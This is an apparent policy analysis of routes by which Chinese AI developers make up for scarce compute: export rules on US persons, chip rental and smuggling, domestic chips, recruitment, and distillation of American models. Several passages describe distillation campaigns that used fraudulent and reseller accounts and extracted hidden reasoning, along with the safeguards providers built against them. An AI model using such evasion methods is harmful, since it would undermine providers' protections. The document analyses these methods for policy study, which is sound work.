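The October 2022 export rules restricted people as well as goods, requiring a "US person" to have a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone physically in the United States, and American companies. The requirement applied to advanced memory and to logic chips with FinFETs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, even when the person's equipment contained nothing American.

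Within days, the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, many of whom now had to consider whether they could keep their jobs. At least one, Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, changed nationality. The company's earlier reports listed him as an American citizen, and its report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese one.

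BIS narrowed the rule in October 2023 by exempting people who work for companies based in the United States or in close partner countries. This meant ASML's American engineers could again do work in China that other rules allowed.

The rule's greatest immediate effect was on servicing machines already in Chinese plants. It does little to prevent recruitment, because most engineers at TSMC, Samsung and ASML are not US persons. South Korea and Taiwan try to stop leaks with their own trade-secret laws, which are usually enforced after an engineer has left. The rule also came late for SMIC, since analysts had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine by July 2022. The rule doesn't cover ordinary commercial research on AI models, so it would not stop an American from taking a job like Yao's at Tencent.

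### Barriers that send researchers to China

Restricting immigration can give a rival the people that other controls are meant to deny it. In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist. It held him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme.

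Today's pressures are milder but affect far more people. In September 2025, the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The next month China launched its K visa, which lets science and technology workers come without a sponsoring employer. The Princeton sociologist Yu Xie said in ICAS's *Coming Home* that Chinese universities see the American changes as "a gift from Trump". The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China.

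If the United States had turned away the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, it would have stopped ten from taking American experience to China, but its institutions would have lost the 87 who stayed. Some of those turned away would have gone to Europe or Canada, and others would have built their careers in China from the start. The strongest counterargument is that one of the ten founded Moonshot, so a head count can understate what a country loses when a few people leave.

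### Whether people replace chips

Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle whether research labour and compute are substitutes. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, gave a more direct, though rough, figure in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He thought the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again. On those numbers, learning everything the foreign developers knew would have helped as much as having four times as many chips. DeepSeek's research has probably closed some of that gap since.

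A fourfold gain may not make up for the shortage of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. ChinaTechNews quotes a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy pretraining. If those companies shared all of China's compute equally, each would have about a twelfth of OpenAI's, or the equivalent of about a third with Liang's full fourfold gain.

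Leaders of Chinese laboratories say they lack chips for experiments as well as for large training runs. At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. Alibaba is rich and has no trouble attracting researchers, but hiring them had not solved its shortage of compute.

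Lambert heard much the same when he visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), he writes that a lack of Nvidia chips limited everyone's progress, although talented researchers were extremely abundant and many core contributors were still students. Chinese developers could use a chip shortage to excuse trailing the Americans, but complaining about it also helps Washington argue that its controls work, which they don't want.

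Skilled staff seem to substitute for purchased data more easily than for chips. Lambert had heard of American laboratories paying over $10 million for a single reinforcement-learning environment, a set of tasks in which a model can practise. Chinese researchers, who think poorly of China's data vendors, spend much of their own time building these environments.

Know-how can become more valuable when chips are scarce. One Chinese laboratory told Lambert's group how long it had spent on a single pretraining run, and the risk shocked him. American companies try to keep such runs to a few months, but a laboratory with a smaller cluster has to run them for longer. He wondered whether the company would have survived if the run had failed. An engineer who can spot trouble early is very valuable to such a laboratory, but it still wouldn't have enough chips for a second attempt.

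Salaries show how much companies will pay for that kind of help. The top packages in China reach 20 million yuan a year, or $2.78 million, according to ChinaTechNews. That much money would rent about 160 H800s for a year at the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed, enough for half of V3's final training run. If a company can rent chips at that price but spends the money on a recruit, it expects the recruit to be worth at least as much as the chips. If it can't, it may use some of the money it would have spent on chips to bid for people instead.

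## How Chinese developers combined these routes, and what happened in late 2026

Leading Chinese developers combine several of these routes in different mixtures. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Alibaba differ most in where their chips are. Chip location began to matter much more in November 2026, when the US government restricted overseas chip rental. American developers were already making distillation harder by then.

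### Four developers compared

In the table, "says" marks a company's own statement, and "alleged" or "reported" marks a claim by someone else. The counts of exchanges with Claude come from Anthropic.

| Developer | Nvidia chips | Chinese chips | Alleged distillation | Published efficiency work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | Says it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs; reported plan to pretrain V5 on Ascend | Over 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in 14 days; GPT-6 Astra | Compressed attention, 8-bit training, overlapping communication with computing |
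| Moonshot | Reported reliance on rented chips abroad; alleged use of Blackwell chips in Thailand | Reported plan to approach Chinese chipmakers | Over 23 million exchanges with Claude in three months; GPT-6 Astra | Few active experts, cheaper attention |
| Zhipu | Number and location unknown | Says it trained GLM-Image on Huawei hardware | Over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days | Says GLM-5.4 matches models about three to four times its size |
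| Alibaba | Reported reliance on rented chips abroad | Designs its own; says Chinese chips will support its training | Over 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months | Small open-weight Qwen models |

The location of the chips is the least certain part of this comparison. Paul Triolo described Moonshot's and Alibaba's reliance on overseas data centres but gave no numbers. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the White House's July accusation against Moonshot concerned Blackwell chips in Thailand, which Michael Kratsios thought the company was probably using for training. Moonshot did not comment. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, a unit of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a caption in The Business Times.

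Triolo told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have both worked with Huawei on systems built around Ascend chips. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since at least July 2025. That month, Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reported that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model could run on just eight H20s. But Zhipu apparently still needs foreign chips, since a person close to the company expects the new rental limits to delay its next flagship model.

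Outsiders can check efficiency work more easily than the distillation allegations. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and examine its design, but they can't tell from the weights whose answers it was trained on. Architecture changes and distillation could both have contributed to K3's gains, although Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

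One company's efficient design may also not suit another. Lambert told Shao that a developer designs its model around its own chips, its training data and how it plans to serve customers. Researchers at some Chinese laboratories thought DeepSeek's V4 was unnecessarily complex.

### Distillation becomes harder

On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign, dating back to July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot.

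In October Anthropic said early evidence from its own measurements suggested that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. OpenAI reported that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

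Employees of Chinese AI companies gave *The Information* a similar account, which SBS summarises in *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. They said American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. Some OpenAI models give worse answers when one account asks too many questions in an hour. One researcher thought the newest models also use slightly unusual words, which leave a statistical fingerprint in any model trained on their text. The employees said it was becoming almost impossible to extract the full reasoning of the best American models. They had no obvious reason to flatter their American rivals, so their account makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims more believable.

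Distillation continued because a model that does useful work has to reveal some of it. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action even if the reasoning stays hidden. A developer can test the resulting code and train on what works. According to SBS, one Chinese company gives the same question to its own model and an American one, then asks the American model to find and correct the faults in the Chinese model's answer.

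### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The main account is a Reuters report of 26 November, which Boursorama republished in French as *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*. Two unnamed people confirmed the missed date, and one of them blamed it partly on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new rental rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

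The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't be the main reason that a model due that month was still in training. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing 750-billion-parameter model that Zhipu used for GLM-5.4. A jump of that size can cause delays without any American action. And a developer may prefer to blame foreign safeguards rather than its own engineering.

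Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November as an interim model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models that have 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, efficiency work has replaced some of the missing compute, at least for one release.

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, and that capacity in China would not be enough to replace it. This person thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, which would come out in about January 2027 on the usual schedule, might slip to around the middle of that year.

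That forecast assumes a greater loss than the rule requires. Data centres can still serve Chinese companies below the licence threshold, and they can apply for a licence to provide more. But a supplier that refuses all Chinese customers can leave Moonshot with less than the rule allows.

The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) relays a report by *The Information*, based on two unnamed people, that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract for B300 chips. At the late-October rental price of $7.72 an hour, that money would rent about 2,200 B300s for a year, roughly ten times the licence threshold. A long contract would probably get a lower price and therefore more chips. The computing wasn't due to start until 2027, so the cancellation didn't reduce what Moonshot was using in November.

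Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the money upfront, compared with the usual 15% or so. *The Information* took this as a sign of how badly Moonshot wanted computing power. CNBC's report on Moonshot's European talks, as relayed by Infobae, gives a different reason, which is that data-centre operators and their lenders wanted more money early in case the US government later banned such deals.

### DeepSeek's estimate of its lag

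A single unnamed source told *The Information* that DeepSeek's researchers estimated their lag behind the best American models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they completely lost access to distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) dates the estimate to October. DeepSeek has not published it or explained how its researchers arrived at it.

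DeepSeek made this estimate before the rental rule came out, although people often quote it as an effect of the chip rules. The estimate implies that distillation was worth three to six months to the company. DeepSeek might be less exposed to the rental rule than Moonshot because it is preparing to use large numbers of Ascend chips, but their delivery is uncertain.

By early December, GLM-5.5's missed date was the only one of these delays that had happened. K4 was not yet due, and the nine-month delay depended on a complete loss of access, which had not occurred.

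### Other teachers, other data centres, other chips

As Anthropic improved its defences, Chinese developers reportedly turned to OpenAI's models, which were easier to extract data from. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* relays another report by *The Information*, which cites people with direct knowledge. They said Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, both released in October, relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra. Neither company has confirmed this, and no one has published logs or training data that would prove it.

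Then OpenAI's models became harder to use too. A source told Reuters that Moonshot had begun collecting answers from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become good enough to be useful teachers. So when one company blocks distillation, Chinese developers can switch to the next-best teacher and lose only the difference between the two. If Lambert is right that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, they may lose little.

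Moving to another country helps less. Four unnamed sources told CNBC about Moonshot's talks to rent Blackwell chips in Europe, and one mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference, while a third knew of some interest in training. None said the company had closed a deal. Another source later told Reuters that Moonshot had stepped up its search in Europe.

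The November rule applies in Europe too. If the 8,000 chips were B300s, the cluster would have about 36 times the computing power that a data centre can provide without a licence. Shipments to European countries don't need the separate licence required for Malaysia and several other countries, so European data centres may be able to get chips more easily, but they still need a licence to serve Moonshot on that scale.

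Some data-centre operators in Southeast Asia are dropping companies that rent chips to Chinese customers. DayOne, a Singapore operator, told its lenders in late November that it was ending contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit that rents 18 megawatts of capacity from it, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. That capacity could power at most about 14,000 H100s. DayOne acted because Megaspeed had been added to the Entity List, and it also wanted to sell shares in the United States. It is not clear whether any of this capacity served Alibaba.

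Chinese chipmakers are the remaining alternative. On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that domestic chips would support all of the company's training. The next day the head of MiniMax, Yan Junjie, reportedly told staff that the company would speed up its move to chips from Huawei and Alibaba. A source told Reuters that Moonshot also planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

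These are plans, and the companies will compete for the same limited output. If Moonshot outbids MiniMax for a batch of Ascends, Moonshot replaces some of its rented chips, but China as a whole gains no computing power.

### Post-training now, pretraining later

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two restrictions affect different stages of development. Defences against distillation affect developers sooner, because they use other models' answers in post-training, including for the smaller updates they release between flagships. Limits on rented computing matter more for pretraining the next flagship, so their effect will appear later.

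The difference in computing shows why. Kimi K3 reportedly uses 104 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, pretraining took:

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

750 H100s, roughly the licence threshold, would need about 15 months for that run at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency. The same chips would need only about four days to fine-tune a model of V3's design on all the answers from the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. A developer limited to 750 chips can therefore keep updating an existing model if it has good examples to train on, but it can't pretrain a new model on K3's scale every six months.

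Zhipu's releases partly fit this pattern. The company could still release GLM-5.4, built from an existing model, while the larger GLM-5.5 was late. But one of Reuters' sources blamed part of GLM-5.5's delay on the defences against distillation, and a new flagship also needs post-training. The two restrictions can therefore delay the same model one after the other.

Chan expects developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware to have a head start. He also thinks the change could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

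### How far behind Chinese models are

Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model reaching it. Epoch AI calculates it from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version limited to cybersecurity.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, instead used data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the result. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an index in points, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives its November scores. Business Today (2026) reports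 the comparison in Stanford University's AI Index.

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, data to 1 September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
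| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points (47 and 65) |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American model | 2.7% |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average that includes the much larger gaps of earlier years. The open-weight comparison covers only 2026 and leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. Barry's figure covers one skill, although Tom's Hardware presents it as a general gap in intelligence.

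Even on one index, a gap can look different in months and in points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress, but Epoch AI gives an average lag of only four months. Both figures can be right if progress came in jumps. For example, a new open-weight model may match a four-month-old closed model just after a much stronger closed model has come out. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by an analyst who writes as scaling01, therefore gives both a range for the current gap and an estimate from the longer trend. The trend estimate depends on the curve fitted to the data and can hide a sudden change.

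Stanford's report says that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but every leading model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. A small percentage gap can also amount to a meaningful lag. On Epoch's index, where OpenAI's o3 scored about 147, a 2.7% gap would be 4 points, or more than three months of progress. This is only an illustration, because Stanford used a different scale.

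Mozilla found the best open-weight model three points behind the leader in the Artificial Analysis figures at the start of September, and by late November the gap was 18 points. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Anthropic had also released stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, so the November rule can't explain its score.

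Tests sometimes need to change. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one fixed set for all models misrepresents how the gap has changed. Once the leading models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, followers appear to catch up even if the leaders are still improving at harder tasks.

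Mozilla also estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates had continued, the gap would have closed. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

All these measures use public release dates or models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. That figure is the author's judgement.

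### How much of the lag distillation removed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of compute. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. It calculates that this should put the American developers about 13 months ahead, and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

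A rough calculation supports the first figure. The compute behind notable models has roughly quadrupled every year, and if better methods triple its effectiveness, a leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A follower with one sixteenth as much would then be behind by:

ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

The 6.5-month estimate is harder to check. IFP based it partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, which probably overstate how much a large flagship model gains from a foreign teacher model. DeepSeek's estimate is a little lower, at three to six months.

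A developer that follows a leader also saves compute, even without distillation. ChinaTalk notes that the datasets and practice environments American developers buy at a premium often go on sale more widely and much more cheaply some months later. A Chinese developer that waits can also avoid methods that have failed elsewhere. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from everything they derive from the United States, including smuggled chips and returning researchers.

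IFP's calculation includes the chips that Chinese developers rented abroad. If the developers lose many of those chips and can't replace them, the 16-fold gap will grow. On the same assumptions, a 32-fold gap would put them about 17 months behind, not counting any gain from distillation.

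## Which routes a combined control regime would have to close

Closing one route slows a developer only if its next-best route is slower. When Anthropic made it harder to distill Claude and the US government limited chip rental, Chinese developers reportedly looked for other models to distill, other data centres and other chips. A government that wants to limit a rival's AI development therefore has to compare the effects of closing different combinations of routes.

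### How closures interact

Suppose a developer can reach the same capability in three months with rented chips, four with smuggled chips or nine with domestic ones, and always takes the fastest route available. Stopping only the rentals delays it by one month. Stopping only the smuggling causes no delay, because the developer would rent anyway. Stopping both delays it by six months. In this invented example, an agency that assessed the smuggling ban separately could wrongly dismiss it as useless.

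Operations researchers study such problems under the name network interdiction. In the version that *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes, a smuggler takes the shortest path through a network, and the authorities choose a limited number of links to block. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, work out when each extra closure does more than the one before and when it does less. If T is the time the developer needs, the two closures strengthen each other when:

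T(rental closed) + T(smuggling closed) < T(both closed) + T(neither closed)

In the example, 4 + 3 is less than 9 + 3.

When a developer needs two inputs together, the government has to block only one of them. Suppose a developer can finish a project in 3 months with both training chips and a foreign model's answers, but needs 9 months if it lacks either or both. Blocking one input adds 6 months, and blocking the other as well adds no further delay, so the government can choose whichever is cheaper to block.

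Developers often use several sources of chips at once. Suppose a project needs 42,000 chip-months of work, and the developer has 4,000 rented chips, 2,000 domestic and 1,000 smuggled, all equally fast. The project takes six months with all three sources, 14 without the rented chips, 8.4 without the domestic ones, and 42 without either. Losing only the rented chips therefore adds 8 months and losing only the domestic ones adds 2.4, but losing both adds 36.

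Closing a route after a developer has started preparing to use it can also lengthen the delay. If the developer has spent three months preparing to use smuggled chips when the authorities stop the supply, and can't reuse any of that work, a 9-month wait becomes 12. But a developer that sees a closure coming can stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before December 2024.

### Which routes replace each other and which need each other

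| Pair | Relationship | Consequence for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rented and domestic chips | Replace each other, imperfectly | Closing one makes the other more valuable |
| Rented and smuggled chips | Replace each other closely | Both need closing |
| Two foreign models used as teachers | Replace each other | Blocking one achieves little if another is nearly as useful |
| Chinese chip plants and foreign equipment | Need each other | Blocking equipment limits chip output, after a delay |
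| Stolen weights and inference chips | Need each other | Chip limits restrict wide use but not a few copies |
| Distillation and training compute | Need each other for a new flagship | Chip limits restrict the whole project more than the fine-tuning |
| Researchers and experimental compute | Probably need each other at the largest scale | Chip limits make recruits less productive |

Rented Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips are better at different jobs, but a developer can still substitute one for the other, because using an Ascend to run models for customers frees an Nvidia chip for training. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, *The Information* reported in July 2026 that Beijing wanted companies to divide the work roughly this way.

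Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips lawfully. According to a Reuters report republished by CNA, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had together ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If each card came just under the 4,800 TPP limit for data-centre chips, the orders would total about 14 billion TPP, roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply for Huawei's entire output in 2026. The true figure could be much lower, and graphics cards are less suited to training large models, but they can still run smaller ones.

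China's domestic chipmaking depends on several inputs, and the scarcest one limits output. In 2026 this was probably memory. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that China's several hundred deep-ultraviolet lithography machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies that year. Refusing to sell China more of these machines would limit future growth, but China would keep the ones it already has. AEI therefore calls for countrywide limits on sales and upgrades.

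Distillation and compute are harder to classify as substitutes or complements. Anthropic stresses that distillation at scale needs chips, while Interconnects calls it "a shortcut to more compute". Both can be right, because distillation can replace some of the compute a developer needs and still be useless without the rest.

Whether a combined regime would have to restrict the recruitment of researchers depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right. If research labour and compute are strong substitutes, a chip embargo makes recruiting more valuable. The Chinese laboratory leaders who complain of too few chips for experiments describe something closer to the opposite case, in which labour and compute are complements.

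### Four tests for each route

The effect of closing a route depends on how much compute the route replaces, how soon, and whether anyone can detect and block its use. The government also has to weigh the burden on everyone else. The table draws on the evidence for each route, but its estimates of speed are rough judgements.

| Route | Compute it replaces | How soon | Detecting and blocking it | Cost to others |
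|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | One for one | Days to months | Feasible for large clusters, through suppliers; hard for small ones | High for Asian data centres |
| Smuggled chips | One for one | Weeks to months | Difficult, because buyers hide behind other companies | Paperwork and delay for honest buyers |
| Chinese chips | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's | Years | Foreign equipment and memory are easier to block than production | Lost sales for equipment and memory makers |
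| Efficient methods | Perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 times a year, for rivals too | Months to years | Almost impossible | High for open research |
| Distillation | Little directly; it mainly saves expert labour, data and experiments | Days to weeks | Partly possible for the model's provider | High if providers close access to everyone |
| Stolen weights | A whole training run, once | Almost immediately | Prevention is possible; detection may come too late | Mostly security costs for the developer |
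| Recruits | Up to fourfold, on Liang Wenfeng's 2024 estimate | Months | Job moves are visible; what people tell colleagues is not | High for researchers and universities |

Chip controls are weaker at detection than they look because they don't provide the monitoring and enforcement they rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they depend on someone to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop equivalent access through the cloud.

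The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours much stricter controls, cites the case of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged him and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China, allegedly using dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive compliance auditors. If the allegations are true, the scheme was more than four times as large as the Texas and Singapore cases combined. Checking factories inside China is harder still. American officials need permission from Chinese authorities, can wait months for a visit and are escorted by Chinese security staff.

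Model providers have better information, because every request passes through their own computers. But Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Closing model access to everyone abroad would remove the need to distinguish distillers from customers. The US government briefly came close to this in 2026, when it required a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Customers abroad regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The original requirement covered allies and ordinary businesses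 as well as potential attackers, and a permanent one would give them all a reason to look for another supplier.

The cost of the limits on chip rental may fall mostly outside the United States. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the limits could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that other customers wanted the chips, so its total revenue would not suffer. If she's right, a data centre in Malaysia that planned its business around Chinese customers would be hurt more than Nvidia. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, which could cost American companies more than the lost sales.

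### Why research and publication are hard to restrict

Efficiency research is the hardest route to detect. About half of the innovations Barnett studied came from experiments that needed little compute. A compute limit strict enough to prevent such experiments would also stop much ordinary university and business research. Chinese researchers do much of the efficiency research themselves, and American rules cannot stop DeepSeek from publishing its results.

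Washington could try to restrict American publications instead. Of the 17 pretraining innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek's V3, 12 came from other researchers, which gives some support for a restriction. But the leading American companies already keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so a restriction would fall mainly on universities and smaller developers, who use published work to train students and check each other's results. Foreign researchers would have less reason to stay in a country where they couldn't publish, and Chinese developers might respond by publishing less of the work that American developers now read for free.

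The benefit of secrecy would also be smaller than it seems, because a method that both countries adopt leaves the ratio of their effective compute unchanged. Secrecy widens the relative gap only if the follower would not soon have found the method on its own.

Restricting open-weight models raises similar problems. An American ban on publishing weights wouldn't remove Kimi K3 from the internet, but it would deprive American companies and researchers of domestic models they can inspect and run themselves.

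### Chips first

Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged Congress in April 2026 to "first hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes" (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)). Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appeared earlier, called advanced chips "the one thing holding China back in AI", according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Nathan Lambert also thinks restricting chips would achieve far more than trying to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible to prevent completely.

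Most of the other routes still require many chips to build a new flagship model or serve a country's users. A laboratory that hires excellent researchers, reads every DeepSeek paper and collects millions of Claude's answers would still need more than a year to pretrain a model of Kimi K3's size on 750 H100s.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that better algorithms have made chips a less reliable chokepoint, and cites DeepSeek's success with limited hardware. This is a good reason not to expect chip controls to stop Chinese progress. It bears less on the gap between the two countries, since American developers can use the same algorithms on more chips. A more serious problem for the chips-first position is that some important uses need hardly any chips, such as running a stolen trillion-parameter model, which takes only two servers.

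"Chips first" also covers several routes that can substitute for each other. As National Law Review explains, the November 2026 rule addresses rental, diversion and foreign plants that make chips for Chinese designers. But its text does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because they have not been exported. To address rentals of those chips, the House committee had proposed restricting what American cloud providers may offer.

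### Closing several routes together

The House committee wants Congress to act on nearly every route at once. Its recommendations include countrywide limits on key chipmaking tools, licences for cloud access, technology to detect diverted chips, and treating covert distillation as industrial espionage. Chatham House proposes controls only on training compute, model use and cloud access, and argues that evading all three would be much harder than evading one or two. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, presents defences against distillation as a complement to chip controls.

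The committee's best evidence comes from lithography. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept extreme-ultraviolet machines out of all of China, and Chinese plants still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Restrictions on older deep-ultraviolet machines covered only certain plants and models, so most other plants could keep buying them. China's share of ASML's sales of these older machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because extreme-ultraviolet machines are also much harder to copy, but it fits the calculation above, since closing a route to some buyers does little when others can use it for them.

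The committee goes further and claims that China could not build a competitive AI industry without foreign equipment, memory, cloud services and model outputs. Nobody has tested this claim. Huawei's Pangu Ultra model is some evidence against it, although the chips used to train it may have contained foreign parts.

A combined regime also needs other countries to enforce it. The Atlantic Council compares the problem with spyware, which dozens of countries agreed to control in 2013. Some countries never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and spyware companies relocated. One answer is to give countries a reason to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty whose members would monitor chip production and could bar non-members from renting chips or using models through an API. This would be a full combined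 regime, but its purpose would be to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, including in the United States.

A combined regime may also be hard to administer. The committee itself says that American export enforcement lacks resources. If the same officials have to police cloud contracts, chip plants, shell companies and millions of model queries, they may do all of it badly, and then the closures would not strengthen each other.

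### Selling some chips to slow Chinese chipmakers

In July 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States should not sell China its best chips but should sell older ones to compete with Huawei (Lowe, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). In theory, each sale takes a customer away from a Chinese chipmaker, leaving it with less money and feedback to improve its products. Jensen Huang made a similar case as head of Nvidia, which stood to earn billions from the sales. In January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS defended the H200 policy by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

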